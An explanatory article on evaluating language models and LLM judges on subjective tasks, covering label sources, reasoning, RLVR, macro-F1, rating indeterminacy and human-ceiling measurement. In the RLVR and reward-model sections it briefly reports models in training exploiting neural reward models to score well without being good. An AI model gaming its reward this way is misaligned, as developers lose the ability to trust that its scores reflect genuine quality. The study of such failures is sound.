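# Evaluating language model reasoning on subjective tasks

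## What is a subjective task, and what does it mean for a model to reason about one?

A *subjective task* is one on which informed people can reasonably give different answers, so correctness depends on human judgement or preference. Arithmetic is different, because if a language model gives 17 × 24 as 408, a calculator can confirm it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, describe subjective tasks as ones with "diverse valid beliefs about what the correct data labels should be". Their main example is hate speech, but they note that people disagree a little even about parts of speech, so subjectivity is a matter of degree.

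Subjective tasks include deciding whether a chatbot's reply is insensitive, choosing the better of two poems, and predicting whether a viewer will play a recommended film. The last is subjective even though the viewer either plays the film or doesn't, because the outcome depends on what that person feels like watching, and another viewer shown the same titles could reasonably do the opposite. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (Ziabari, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of this prediction at Netflix, classes the quality of a recommendation as subjective for that reason.

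### Where the right answer comes from

Scoring a model requires reference answers. On a subjective task, these can come from raters who apply a written guideline, from one person's taste, or from a record of what a user did. People can easily group all three under the word "preference", but a model can score well against one and badly against another.

For the chatbot reply, the correct label usually comes from a guideline. A company writes down what counts as insensitive, has raters apply the guideline, and treats their labels as the truth, as Netflix does in the judging tasks that *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies. An experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how much guidelines can increase agreement. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Average agreement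 was 73.9% in the group that answered from personal feeling and 93.7% in the group that used detailed guidelines. A control group, which had to decide whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech" with only a short definition, agreed 72.5% of the time, no better than the personal feeling group. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is complete, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. Detailed guidelines can therefore help people agree on how to apply a rule, but that agreement is not evidence that the rule is good or that the raters believe in it.

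Even when the rule is fixed, labels depend on how the researcher asks the question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented simple codes for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Some participants saw the code and judged whether an item broke it. Others never saw the code and only marked whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content in a meal, and the researchers worked out the violations from those features. Each setting had 2,000 items, with 20 people per item in each condition. The feature-based method produced more violations in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments, so people who knew they were judging violations were more lenient. It is therefore hard to derive a guideline label from the guideline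 and the facts alone, and two companies with the same rulebook could end up with different "correct" answers.

If a reader wants to know which of two poems they will like better, they are the only authority on the answer. A reader who prefers a limerick to a sonnet has made no error, even if a panel of critics prefers the sonnet. This makes labels hard to collect, because nobody else can supply them and few readers will supply thousands.

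Behaviour is the easiest source of labels to collect, because services already record it and no rater has to read anything. Ziabari and colleagues take their labels from logs of the Netflix homepage, which arranges titles in rows. A row counts as a "play" if the viewer played something from it, and the rows above it, which the viewer scrolled past, count as "skips". But a viewer may well skip a row of films they would have enjoyed on another night, or skip it simply because they came to finish a series.

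*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that inferring users' preferences from their behaviour can fail even for a platform that wants only to please them. A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, so the host can't tell from this whether to refill it. The paper models each user as having two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and the reflective self decides only when the impulsive self has no interest. If the reflective self made every decision, longer sessions would mean happier users, and a platform could safely infer preferences from behaviour. When the impulsive self makes some of the decisions, a longer session can mean that the content has become more worthwhile or merely that users find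 it harder to stop. The result is theoretical, and how often the inference fails on a real service is an empirical question.

Each source can therefore be a poor guide to the others. A reply can satisfy every line of the rubric and still hurt the customer who receives it, and a customer can take offence at a reply that the rubric rightly allows. A viewer who sincerely names documentaries as a favourite may play sitcoms every night. In that case, the stated taste is a poor guide to the viewing log, and the log is a poor guide to what the viewer would choose on reflection. People also click on things that a guideline forbids. When a study reports that a model got a subjective task "right", it matters which of these sources the model's answer matched.

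### Reasoning before answering

In this field, *reasoning* means text that a model generates before its answer. The simplest way to get it is through the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. Prompts commonly include a few solved examples, and in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to each one. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the working shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then given a new problem, about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples had no working, but when they included it, the model wrote out its own steps and reached the correct answer, 9.

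Eight such examples were enough to more than double the success rate of the largest models on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems. Small models did not improve, and on single-step problems the gain was tiny or negative. Wei and colleagues also tried putting the working after the answer, or replacing it with a row of dots. Neither helped much, which suggests that the words themselves were useful and that they had to come first. The tests also covered commonsense questions and puzzles with symbols, but all of them had an answer key.

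A *reasoning model* needs no such prompting, because its developer has trained it to produce long reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is a detailed account of how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. It describes an early version, R1-Zero, whose training ran roughly as follows.

1. The model receives a problem and writes 16 attempts, each consisting of some reasoning and a final answer in a fixed format.
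2. A program checks the final answers. In mathematics it compares them with the known solution; in programming it runs the code on prepared test cases.
3. A correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one does not. Apart from a reward for keeping to the format, the reasoning earns nothing in itself.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts that scored above the average of their group become more likely. Then the cycle starts again with new problems.

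During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew much longer, although the training did not reward length.

This method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a procedure that replaces the model of human preferences used in earlier methods with a checking function. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) calls it a leading way to improve language models on mathematics and code.

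It developed there for good reasons. Training R1-Zero involved more than five million attempts, which is too many for a panel of raters to mark but not for a program. A program that compares two numbers is also hard to exploit, whereas DeepSeek-AI had observed that when a neural network assigns the rewards, the model in training tends to find answers that score well without being good. And the underlying model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it got some early attempts right, which training could then reinforce. None of these advantages is certain when the task is choosing between poems. DeepSeek-AI gives writing as its example of a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

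### Reward models and LLM judges

When no program can check an answer, developers usually use a *reward model*, which is trained to score responses by how much people are expected to prefer them. To train the final version of R1 for general helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI built a reward model from 66,000 pairs of responses. The preferences came from an earlier DeepSeek model rather than directly from people. That model compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the company kept only the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek-AI used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training, because it had found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit the reward.

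The earlier DeepSeek model was acting there as an *LLM judge*, a language model used to rate or compare outputs in place of a human rater. An LLM judge takes instructions in ordinary language, so a company can ask it "does this reply violate the following guideline?" about every reply its chatbot produces. Netflix uses such judges to check conversational queries and generated responses for sensitivity and quality. Ziabari and colleagues want a judge that can estimate from past logs whether a new set of recommendations would work before it is tried on real viewers, since live experiments are slow and can give people a worse service while they run. This judge has to match each individual viewer, whereas most LLM judges, they point out, assess general qualities such as helpfulness or safety, on which the developer assumes a broad consensus.

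Many of the models available for these jobs learned to reason largely on problems whose answers a program could check. That reasoning may carry over to tasks whose answers can't be checked this way. A guideline has clauses and exceptions, and working through them in writing might help for the same reason it helps with word problems about apples and tennis balls. But Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, distinguish formal reasoning, the rule-governed handling of symbols in logic, mathematics and code, from the informal, intuitive judgement that people use in everyday and social life. RLVR has mostly trained formal reasoning, while spotting an insensitive reply draws heavily on informal judgement. Among failures of informal judgement, their survey reports that models often contradict themselves on moral questions when the wording changes slightly. Kapoor,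 Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, though the open-ended work they have in mind is mainly long research projects.

### Keeping score

Both Netflix studies report their results in *macro-F1* because plain accuracy can favor a judge that never finds anything. Suppose raters have labelled 100 chatbot replies and found 10 of them insensitive. Judge A marks every reply acceptable, so it agrees with the raters on 90 replies and its accuracy is 90%. Judge B flags 15 replies, 7 correctly and 8 wrongly. It agrees with the raters on those 7 and on the 82 acceptable replies it didn't flag, so its accuracy is 89%.

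The F1 score looks at one class at a time. *Precision* is the share of the judge's flags that were right, which for judge B is 7 out of 15, or 0.47. *Recall* is the share of the insensitive replies that the judge caught, 7 out of 10, or 0.70. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives judge B an F1 score of 0.56 on the insensitive class, and the same calculation gives 0.94 on the acceptable class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the class F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

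| | Accuracy | F1, insensitive | F1, acceptable | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Judge B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Accuracy and macro-F1 also differ in practice. One of the judges that Dong and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 90.6% and a macro-F1 of 0.851. Papers use two different formulas for macro-F1, which matters when comparing their results. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as in the table. The other averages precision and recall over the classes first and then combines them. Opitz and Burst (2019) show in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first and can give one up to 0.5 higher. For judge B the difference is small, 0.76 against 0.75. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula because the second gives too high a score to judges whose errors are mostly in one direction.

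Accuracy and macro-F1 both measure agreement with a *gold label*, the single answer per item that an evaluation treats as correct, often a majority vote of human raters, so neither can correct for problems in the labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* that some items have more than one correct response. Some of judge B's eight false alarms, for example, could be replies that nearly half of the raters also found insensitive.

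## What does a score mean when people disagree about the answer?

A gold label chosen by majority vote doesn't show how close the vote was. If six of ten raters call a chatbot's reply insensitive, the label is "insensitive", just as it would be if all ten had said so.

Dropping the minority's labels does little harm when those raters misread the reply, but it matters more when they read it carefully and disagreed. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 on every item in a test. A judge that always picks the majority's answer scores 100% against the gold labels, but it agrees with a rater picked at random for each item only 60% of the time. The 100% measures how well the judge predicts a majority vote, and the 60% measures how often a single user would agree with the judge.

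People do worse than this judge on both measures. A randomly chosen rater matches the gold label 60% of the time, and two randomly chosen raters match each other 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A judge can therefore score far above any human rater without being more perceptive, because it predicts what most people will say while raters give their own opinions.

The example also assumes that the gold label matches the population's majority view, which a handful of ratings can't guarantee. If the population is split 60 to 40, the minority view wins a vote of five randomly drawn raters about 32% of the time. With three raters the figure is 35%, and with one it is 40%. A judge that always gave the population's majority view would therefore score only 68% on these items against five-rater labels, and the missing 32 points would look like mistakes by the judge. Reducing the chance of a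 wrong label below 5% would take roughly 65 raters per item. When 95% of people agree on an item, three raters get the label right more than 99% of the time, so the problem mainly affects items that people dispute.

### Raters who would accept either answer

A gold label also hides a single rater's doubt. A rater deciding whether "nice work, genius" is toxic may think that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, because it depends on who said it to whom. Guerdan and colleagues say this happens when a task is ambiguous, because the rater lacks the context to tell what the speaker meant, or vague, because a concept such as "stereotype" has no clear definition. They later named the result *rating indeterminacy*, meaning that more than one rating of an item is reasonable.

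Most evaluations use *forced choice*, where the rater must select one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this with asking for a *response set*, all the answers the rater finds reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both.

Their model separates three things that a recorded rating mixes together. Each rater has a stable response set, the answers they would accept every time if they read carefully. Rater error can change it, for instance when a tired rater overlooks a slur and ticks only "no". A rater who still has two answers left must then pick one of them. For any item, Guerdan and colleagues write this as

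O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* lists the share of raters with each stable response set, E holds the probabilities that error turns one set into another, F holds the probabilities of picking each answer from a given set, and O lists the shares that the evaluator sees. The model uses the same E and F for all raters, which is a simplification, since some people surely lean towards "yes" more than others.

Suppose 100 raters judge whether a comment is toxic, and none of them makes errors. Thirty would accept only "yes", 30 would accept only "no", and 40 would accept either. If the 40 who accept either answer say "no" three quarters of the time, the evaluator records 30 + 10 = 40 votes for "yes" and 30 + 30 = 60 for "no". The gold label is "not toxic", although 70 of the 100 raters think "toxic" is a reasonable answer. A different population, in which 40 people would accept only "yes" and 60 only "no", would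 produce the same votes.

No statistical method can recover the difference from the votes alone. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even without rater error, forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning it has an answer option for every possible response set. A yes-or-no question would need a "maybe" option and an instruction to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

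### How a good judge can look bad

Suppose a person and an LLM judge both accept "yes" and "no" as reasonable answers for the same comment. The person answers "no" because they are reluctant to accuse anybody, while the judge answers "yes" because it tends to flag doubtful content. The evaluation records a disagreement, although their response sets are identical.

This can reverse the ranking of two judges. The raters in the table below are the 100 people from the earlier example. Over many ratings of the comment, Judge C produces the same mix of response sets as the raters, but it answers "yes" in three quarters of doubtful cases. Judge D never marks both answers as reasonable, and answers "yes" on 40% of runs and "no" on 60%.

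| | Raters | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | no | yes | no |
| Share choosing "yes" | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Share accepting "yes" | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Share accepting "no" | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Decision, if half must accept "yes" | flag | flag | allow |

Judge D would come out best in a conventional evaluation because it matches both the majority and the exact split of votes. But a company that wants to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should choose judge C. The cutoff is a policy decision. A children's service might set it lower, and a political debate forum might set it higher.

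Guerdan and colleagues test judges on two uses. In *content filtering*, the judge decides which outputs to allow, and its score is how often its decisions match the raters'. In *prevalence estimation*, the judge estimates how common a property is, such as the percentage of a chatbot's replies that are toxic, and its score is the gap between its percentage and the raters'. A judge that does well on one may do badly on the other. For example, if a judge reviews 100 replies, flags 10 harmless ones and misses 10 toxic ones, it gets the percentage exactly right but makes 20 wrong decisions.

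They first simulated raters and judges, so they knew the true response sets. With only one rating per item, the decision to allow or suppress differed from the whole population's decision for 30% of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. Fully specifying the task helped about as much, since one rating per item then worked as well as three on an underspecified task.

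Rater error mattered less than expected for choosing a judge. Errors by human raters lower the scores of all the judges being compared, so the ranking usually stays the same. Differences in how the judges break ties can change it. But rater errors did badly distort the prevalence estimates. An evaluator can therefore tolerate some careless raters when picking the better of two judges, but not when reporting what percentage of outputs are toxic.

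### The toxicity experiment

Guerdan and colleagues then used five commercial models as judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of comments that people had rated for toxicity. The original raters each had to pick one option, and the published data combine "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knows what share of the raters in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues called this share β and tried values from 0 to 0.4.

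For each value, they checked which judge an evaluator would pick under different measures of agreement, and how often that judge would make the same filtering decision as the raters. The table compares the judge picked by agreement with the majority, the judge picked by the squared difference between the raters' response-set shares and its own, and the best judge available.

| Assumed β | Picked by majority agreement | Picked by response sets | Best available |
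|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The paper's headline result is that the conventional method can choose a judge that performs 34% worse than the alternative, which matches the gap between 0.55 and 0.84 at β = 0.3. But the conventional method picked the best judge whenever β was 0.2 or less, and the response-set method did very badly at β = 0. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of measure matters, but much weaker evidence that response sets are the right choice, because that depends on β, which the researchers had to assume.

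The top score isn't evidence of great skill, either. Mistral Small made the right decision on 6% of comments at β = 0 and on all of them at β = 0.4. It seems to flag nearly every comment, so its score rises as the share that counts as toxic grows from a few comments to almost all of them.

The final version, published at NeurIPS in 2025 as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, is broader, covering 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. The largest shortfall is now 31%, though an evaluator shouldn't expect to lose that much on a typical task. In an example from the paper's code repository, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks only fourth under forced choice. Such reversals are common across tasks, according to the repository.

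This comparison arguably favours response sets from the start, because it also uses them to define a correct filtering decision. Someone who thinks a platform should remove a comment only if most people, when pressed, call it toxic would have little reason to accept that definition, since forced choices are the relevant data for that policy. The stronger case for response sets is that they let a company see how many people are in doubt and decide what to do about it. With forced choice, that decision depends on which way the raters happen to lean.

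Another worry is that raters might tick every box. Guerdan and colleagues reply that forcing raters to choose one answer would only hide their uncertainty. They also think response sets may be easier for raters on simple questions, because they don't have to break ties, but may take longer when there are many options.

### Asking the same judge twice

A language model acting as a judge may give a story 3 out of 5 on one run and 5 on the next, with the same prompt, because it usually generates text partly at random. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured this on several text-generation tasks and found that LLM judges' ratings were inconsistent across runs. They describe the ratings in the worst case as "almost arbitrary".

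Ratings can also cluster at the high end of the scale, which makes the instability harder to notice. Suppose a judge gives story A a 5 on half of its runs, a 4 on 30% and a 3 on 20%. It gives story B a 5 on 40% of runs, a 3 on 30% and a 2 on 30%. The most common rating is 5 for both, so an evaluator who keeps only that rating sees a tie, even though the averages are 4.3 and 3.5. An evaluator who runs the judge once on each story will see A win 54% of the time, a tie 26%, and B win 20%.

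Averaging over repeated runs fixes this kind of noise, and the instructions for reproducing Guerdan and colleagues' experiments specify ten ratings per item from each judge. Averaging doesn't fix a consistent bias, so a judge that always scores longer stories higher will still do so on average. The spread of a judge's ratings across runs also may not resemble the spread of opinion among people, and this has to be tested separately.

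### How well do people do?

Even with a stable judge and many raters, a score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how well a person would have scored, a figure known as the *human ceiling*. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how much work it takes to measure one. The paper's benchmark, built in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

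Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

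The first round of scores produced 53% agreement, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. It rose to 68% only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. When Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals, agreement reached 83% for proposals written for the same prompt, though on fewer than 20 pairs, and 79% for proposals from different prompts. They then limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

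The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of those pairs, 17 points below a typical expert. Since a typical expert also disagrees with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs, the model was not necessarily wrong on the other 40%. If Baig and colleagues had kept every first-round judgement, the typical expert's score would have been 53%, and a model at 60% would have appeared to beat the experts.

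The ceiling is uncertain. Different ways of choosing which pairs to drop gave figures from 70% to 82%. For some pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate can combine one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. A more common method, which requires the same person to have scored both, gives 83%, but Baig and colleagues could apply it to only 50 of the 92 pairs.

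"Ceiling" is also slightly misleading, because a model could exceed it. If each researcher independently matches the field's consensus with probability p, two researchers agree when both match it or both miss it, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77 and p is about 0.87. Under that assumption, a model that always picked the consensus answer would score about 87% against one researcher's labels, ten points above the 77% agreement between researchers.

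The models' scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way. Fable 5 beat Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 59%, by about one pair. The 92 pairs are drawn from just 50 proposals, so a model that misjudges one popular proposal can get several pairs wrong. Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. Of the 19 models Baig and colleagues tested, the newest, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 51%, and the oldest, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, scored 56%.

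Some of the models' errors have an identifiable cause. The instructions told researchers to judge the ideas themselves and ignore how well each one answered its prompt. The models received the same instructions but were still influenced by the prompt. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one. Swapping the order of two proposals also shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum, but no other model improved consistently across the two formats tested.

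The recorded discussions partly explain why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time might resolve many of these disagreements. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. Informed people can still disagree about these things after a long conversation, so assigning a gold label means choosing one side.

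Researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. The 77% is therefore a ceiling for quick judgements by experts, and a month of work on each proposal might produce different labels.

### What an evaluation should report

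An evaluation should publish all the ratings for each item alongside the gold label. Readers could then check whether a judge's errors, such as judge B's eight false alarms, were on replies that divided the raters or on replies that every rater found harmless. Evaluators who have already collected forced choices don't need to start again, because according to Guerdan and colleagues, about 100 items rated with both forced choices and response sets are enough to estimate the missing response sets reasonably well.

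The human ceiling should be measured on the same items and with the same instructions as the model's score. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines raised agreement from about 74% to 94%. A judge that agreed with raters 80% of the time would do better than most people without the guidelines but poorly with them.

The evaluator should also keep each person's own vote out of the label they are compared with. On items with a 60 to 40 split, a rater agrees with the majority of a group of three 76% of the time if they belong to the group, but only 53% of the time if they don't. An evaluator who leaves the rater's vote in could set the ceiling more than 20 points too high and conclude that a good judge falls short of human performance.

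Finally, readers need to know whose ratings a score is based on. In TASTE, each gold label is the preference of one researcher. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none. All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. Other researchers checked the labels, and the 77% agreement suggests that the labels are more than personal quirks. Still, a model that scored 90% might mainly have learned the taste of two people. When clicks or plays are used as labels, each label usually comes from only one person, and there is no second opinion to compare it with.

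## Does reasoning before answering improve judgements on subjective tasks?

Reasoning helps with some subjective judgements and not with others. It has raised models' scores at recognising sarcasm and telling similar emotions apart. It has made little difference to deciding whether a film review is positive, and in tests at Netflix it slightly lowered a leading commercial model's scores on three of four tasks. The studies are hard to compare because they change different things. Some prompt a model to write out its reasons, some switch on a thinking mode that the developer trained into the model, and some compare two separate models, which may differ in many other ways.

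### Netflix's four checks

Dong and colleagues tested LLM judges on four yes-or-no questions from Netflix's recommendation service. The judges had to decide whether a user's query breaks the sensitivity guidelines, whether the generated reply complies with them, whether the reply's text answers the query adequately, and whether the recommended title fits the query. Raters produced the gold labels by applying Netflix's production rubrics.

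The researchers wrote three prompts for each task: one for the answer alone, one for an explanation followed by the answer, and one for reasoning and an answer in separate tagged fields. The table gives macro-F1 for two small open models and a commercial general-purpose model that the paper does not name. The commercial model's "reasoning" scores come from the tagged format, and the explanation format gave similar scores.

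| Task | Commercial, answer only | Commercial, reasoning | Mistral-7B, answer only | Mistral-7B, reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, answer only | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.748 | 0.805 |
| Reply sensitivity | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.561 | 0.520 |
| Text quality | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.458 | 0.512 |
| Title quality | 0.513 | 0.520 | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.544 | 0.539 |

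Reasoning helped Mistral on all four tasks, Qwen on two and the commercial model on one, though the commercial model's scores changed by only 0.003 to 0.016. The paper reports that scores varied by less than 0.01 from run to run, but this measures the models' consistency on these items, not how much the scores would change with different ones. The paper doesn't give the size of its test sets. If a test had 500 items, a drop of 0.014 in accuracy would mean seven fewer correct answers.

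Some of the scores are also too low to be good evidence about judgement. On title quality, every model scored between 0.50 and 0.55, and a coin toss would score 0.50 if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Mistral's score on text quality rose from 0.402, which is lower than judge A's 0.47 for calling every reply acceptable. Reasoning may only have stopped Mistral from giving the same answer to nearly everything.

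The commercial model's largest gap between answer-only and reasoning scores appeared when it judged each reply eight times, with some randomness, and the researchers took the most common answer. On reply sensitivity, this raised the answer-only score from 0.622 to 0.690 and lowered the reasoning score from 0.619 to 0.574. Voting favours the answer a model usually gives. If the model is right about a reply on 60% of attempts, a vote of eight is right 71% of the time (splitting ties evenly), but at 40%, the vote is right only 29% of the time. The drop in the reasoning score therefore suggests that reasoning repeatedly led the model to the same wrong answer on some replies.

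The rise to 0.690 is harder to explain. In the single-answer test, a model that replies with just "yes" or "no" already gives the word to which it assigns the higher probability, and a vote should nearly always pick the same word. Some other difference between the two set-ups may have contributed to the gap, so the gap is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks.

Dong and colleagues also tested a commercial reasoning model. It scored below the general-purpose model's answer-only results on every task, but it is a different model, so its reasoning may not be the cause. It is fairer to compare the reasoning model's own results at different effort settings. Raising the setting from low to high lowered its scores by about 0.02 on query sensitivity and text quality, raised its score by 0.016 on reply sensitivity, and made no difference on title quality.

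The paper doesn't report how often the raters agreed with each other, so there is no human ceiling to compare with a score such as 0.62 on reply sensitivity. Outsiders can't calculate one because the data are private.

### The shuffled-reasoning test

In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model can learn a point of view from examples of reasoning. They had six models label texts with any of seven groups of emotions, or any of six moral values such as care and loyalty. Two experts wrote the reasoning for the example texts.

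1. The model receives 15 example texts, each with its correct labels and an expert's reasoning. It then reasons about 100 new texts and labels them.
2. The researchers build a second prompt by drawing the texts, the reasoning and the labels separately at random. A text about a funeral might come with reasoning about a joke and the label "anger". This prompt still shows the format and the possible labels, but it contains no useful information about which text should get which label.
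3. The model labels the same 100 texts using the shuffled prompt. Its answers now reflect the associations it had before it saw any examples, which the researchers call its *prior*.
4. The researchers measure how closely the answers from step 1 match the human labels, and how closely they match the answers from step 3.

One of the similarity measures divides the number of labels that two answers share by the number of distinct labels that appear in either. "Joy, optimism" and "joy, surprise" share one label out of three, so their similarity is 0.33.

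In the larger models, the answers in step 1 stayed closer to the model's prior. If the model had learned from the experts how people label these texts, its answers should have moved away from the prior and towards the human labels. Shuffling the reasoning changed the answers more in the less capable models. Compared with giving examples that had only labels, asking for reasoning did not improve results on morality, and on emotion it clearly helped only the smallest model.

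The researchers still judged 81% of GPT-4o mini's reasoning about morality to be reasonable after the shuffled prompt, compared with 99% after the correct one. A person who read only the reasoning would therefore have had little warning that the examples were nonsense. But the model's labels followed from its reasoning only 48% of the time after the shuffled prompt, compared with 87% after the correct one.

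The comparison in step 4 is slightly biased against the models, because two sets of answers from the same model will usually resemble each other more than they resemble human labels, especially when people disagree about the labels. The researchers partly allowed for this by repeating the test with the second expert's reasoning, which shows how much a model's answers vary between two valid prompts. With only 100 texts per dataset, though, small differences mean little. The result is also about learning from examples, and a model that keeps the same prior might still apply it better after reasoning. None of these 2024 models was a reasoning model.

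### Irony, sarcasm and emotion

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested nine newer models on five classification tasks. It classes two as objective: sorting news by topic and sorting questions by the type of answer they call for. It classes the other three as subjective: deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive, whether a tweet is ironic and whether a tweet is sarcastic. The people who wrote the tweets supplied the sarcasm labels.

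They conclude that reasoning helps more on subjective tasks. The table shows the average change in macro-F1, in points out of 100, compared with answering directly. "Short" reasoning means adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, and "long" reasoning allows about four times as much text.

| Task | Four small models, short | Five large models, short | Five large models, long |
|---|---|---|---|
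| News topic | +3.5 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Question type | −6.1 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Film review sentiment | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Irony | +8.2 | −0.4 | +2.4 |
| Sarcasm | +7.5 | +1.3 | +5.1 |

The small models' gains on irony and sarcasm come entirely from Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which improved by about 20 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8 points on irony and 10 on sarcasm, and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. Gemma and Qwen had a lot of room to improve because, without reasoning, they labelled only 29% and 32% of the sarcasm tweets correctly. This is much worse than random guessing, probably because they called most tweets sarcastic.

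For the large models, short reasoning made little difference on any task. Long reasoning raised sarcasm scores by 12.5 points for Kimi-K2, 10.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4.4 for GPT-5.2, but scores fell slightly for Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max. Gemini may have been reasoning even when it gave "direct" answers. Judging by the paper's efficiency figures, its direct answers to the sarcasm items used almost nine times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) as DeepSeek's. If so, the test compared Gemini's hidden reasoning with hidden plus visible reasoning.

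More elaborate methods produced larger gains and larger losses. One of them, *tree of thoughts*, has a model explore several lines of reasoning and keep the most promising. It raised Qwen3-8B's irony score from 44 to 79 but cut GPT-4o mini's score on news topics from 83 to 48.

Even the objective tasks have labels that an informed person might question. The dataset labels the question "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as "human". One model chose that label when it answered directly, but chose "description" after reasoning. This counts as an error, although someone who asks the question probably does want a description. Some of the harm that reasoning seems to do may therefore be a failure to follow the dataset's conventions.

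Huang and Wang (2026) found a similar divide between simple and fine-grained judgements of sentiment. In *Task Complexity Matters*, they tested 504 combinations of model, mode, dataset and number of worked examples. The models sorted film reviews into positive and negative, product reviews into five grades, and comments into 27 emotions. Seven models had a thinking mode that the researchers could switch on and off. They also compared five reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. One was DeepSeek-R1, which was built from DeepSeek-V3. The other four were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, a process called *distillation*.

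The table shows the average change in F1, in points. "With examples" takes each model at the number of examples that suited it best.

| Comparison | Film reviews (2 classes) | Product reviews (5 classes) | Emotions (27 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on or off, no examples | +0.5 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Thinking on or off, with examples | −0.3 | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Reasoning or ordinary model, no examples | −5.9 | −7.6 | −2.2 |
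| Reasoning or ordinary model, with examples | −1.3 | −5.2 | +2.0 |

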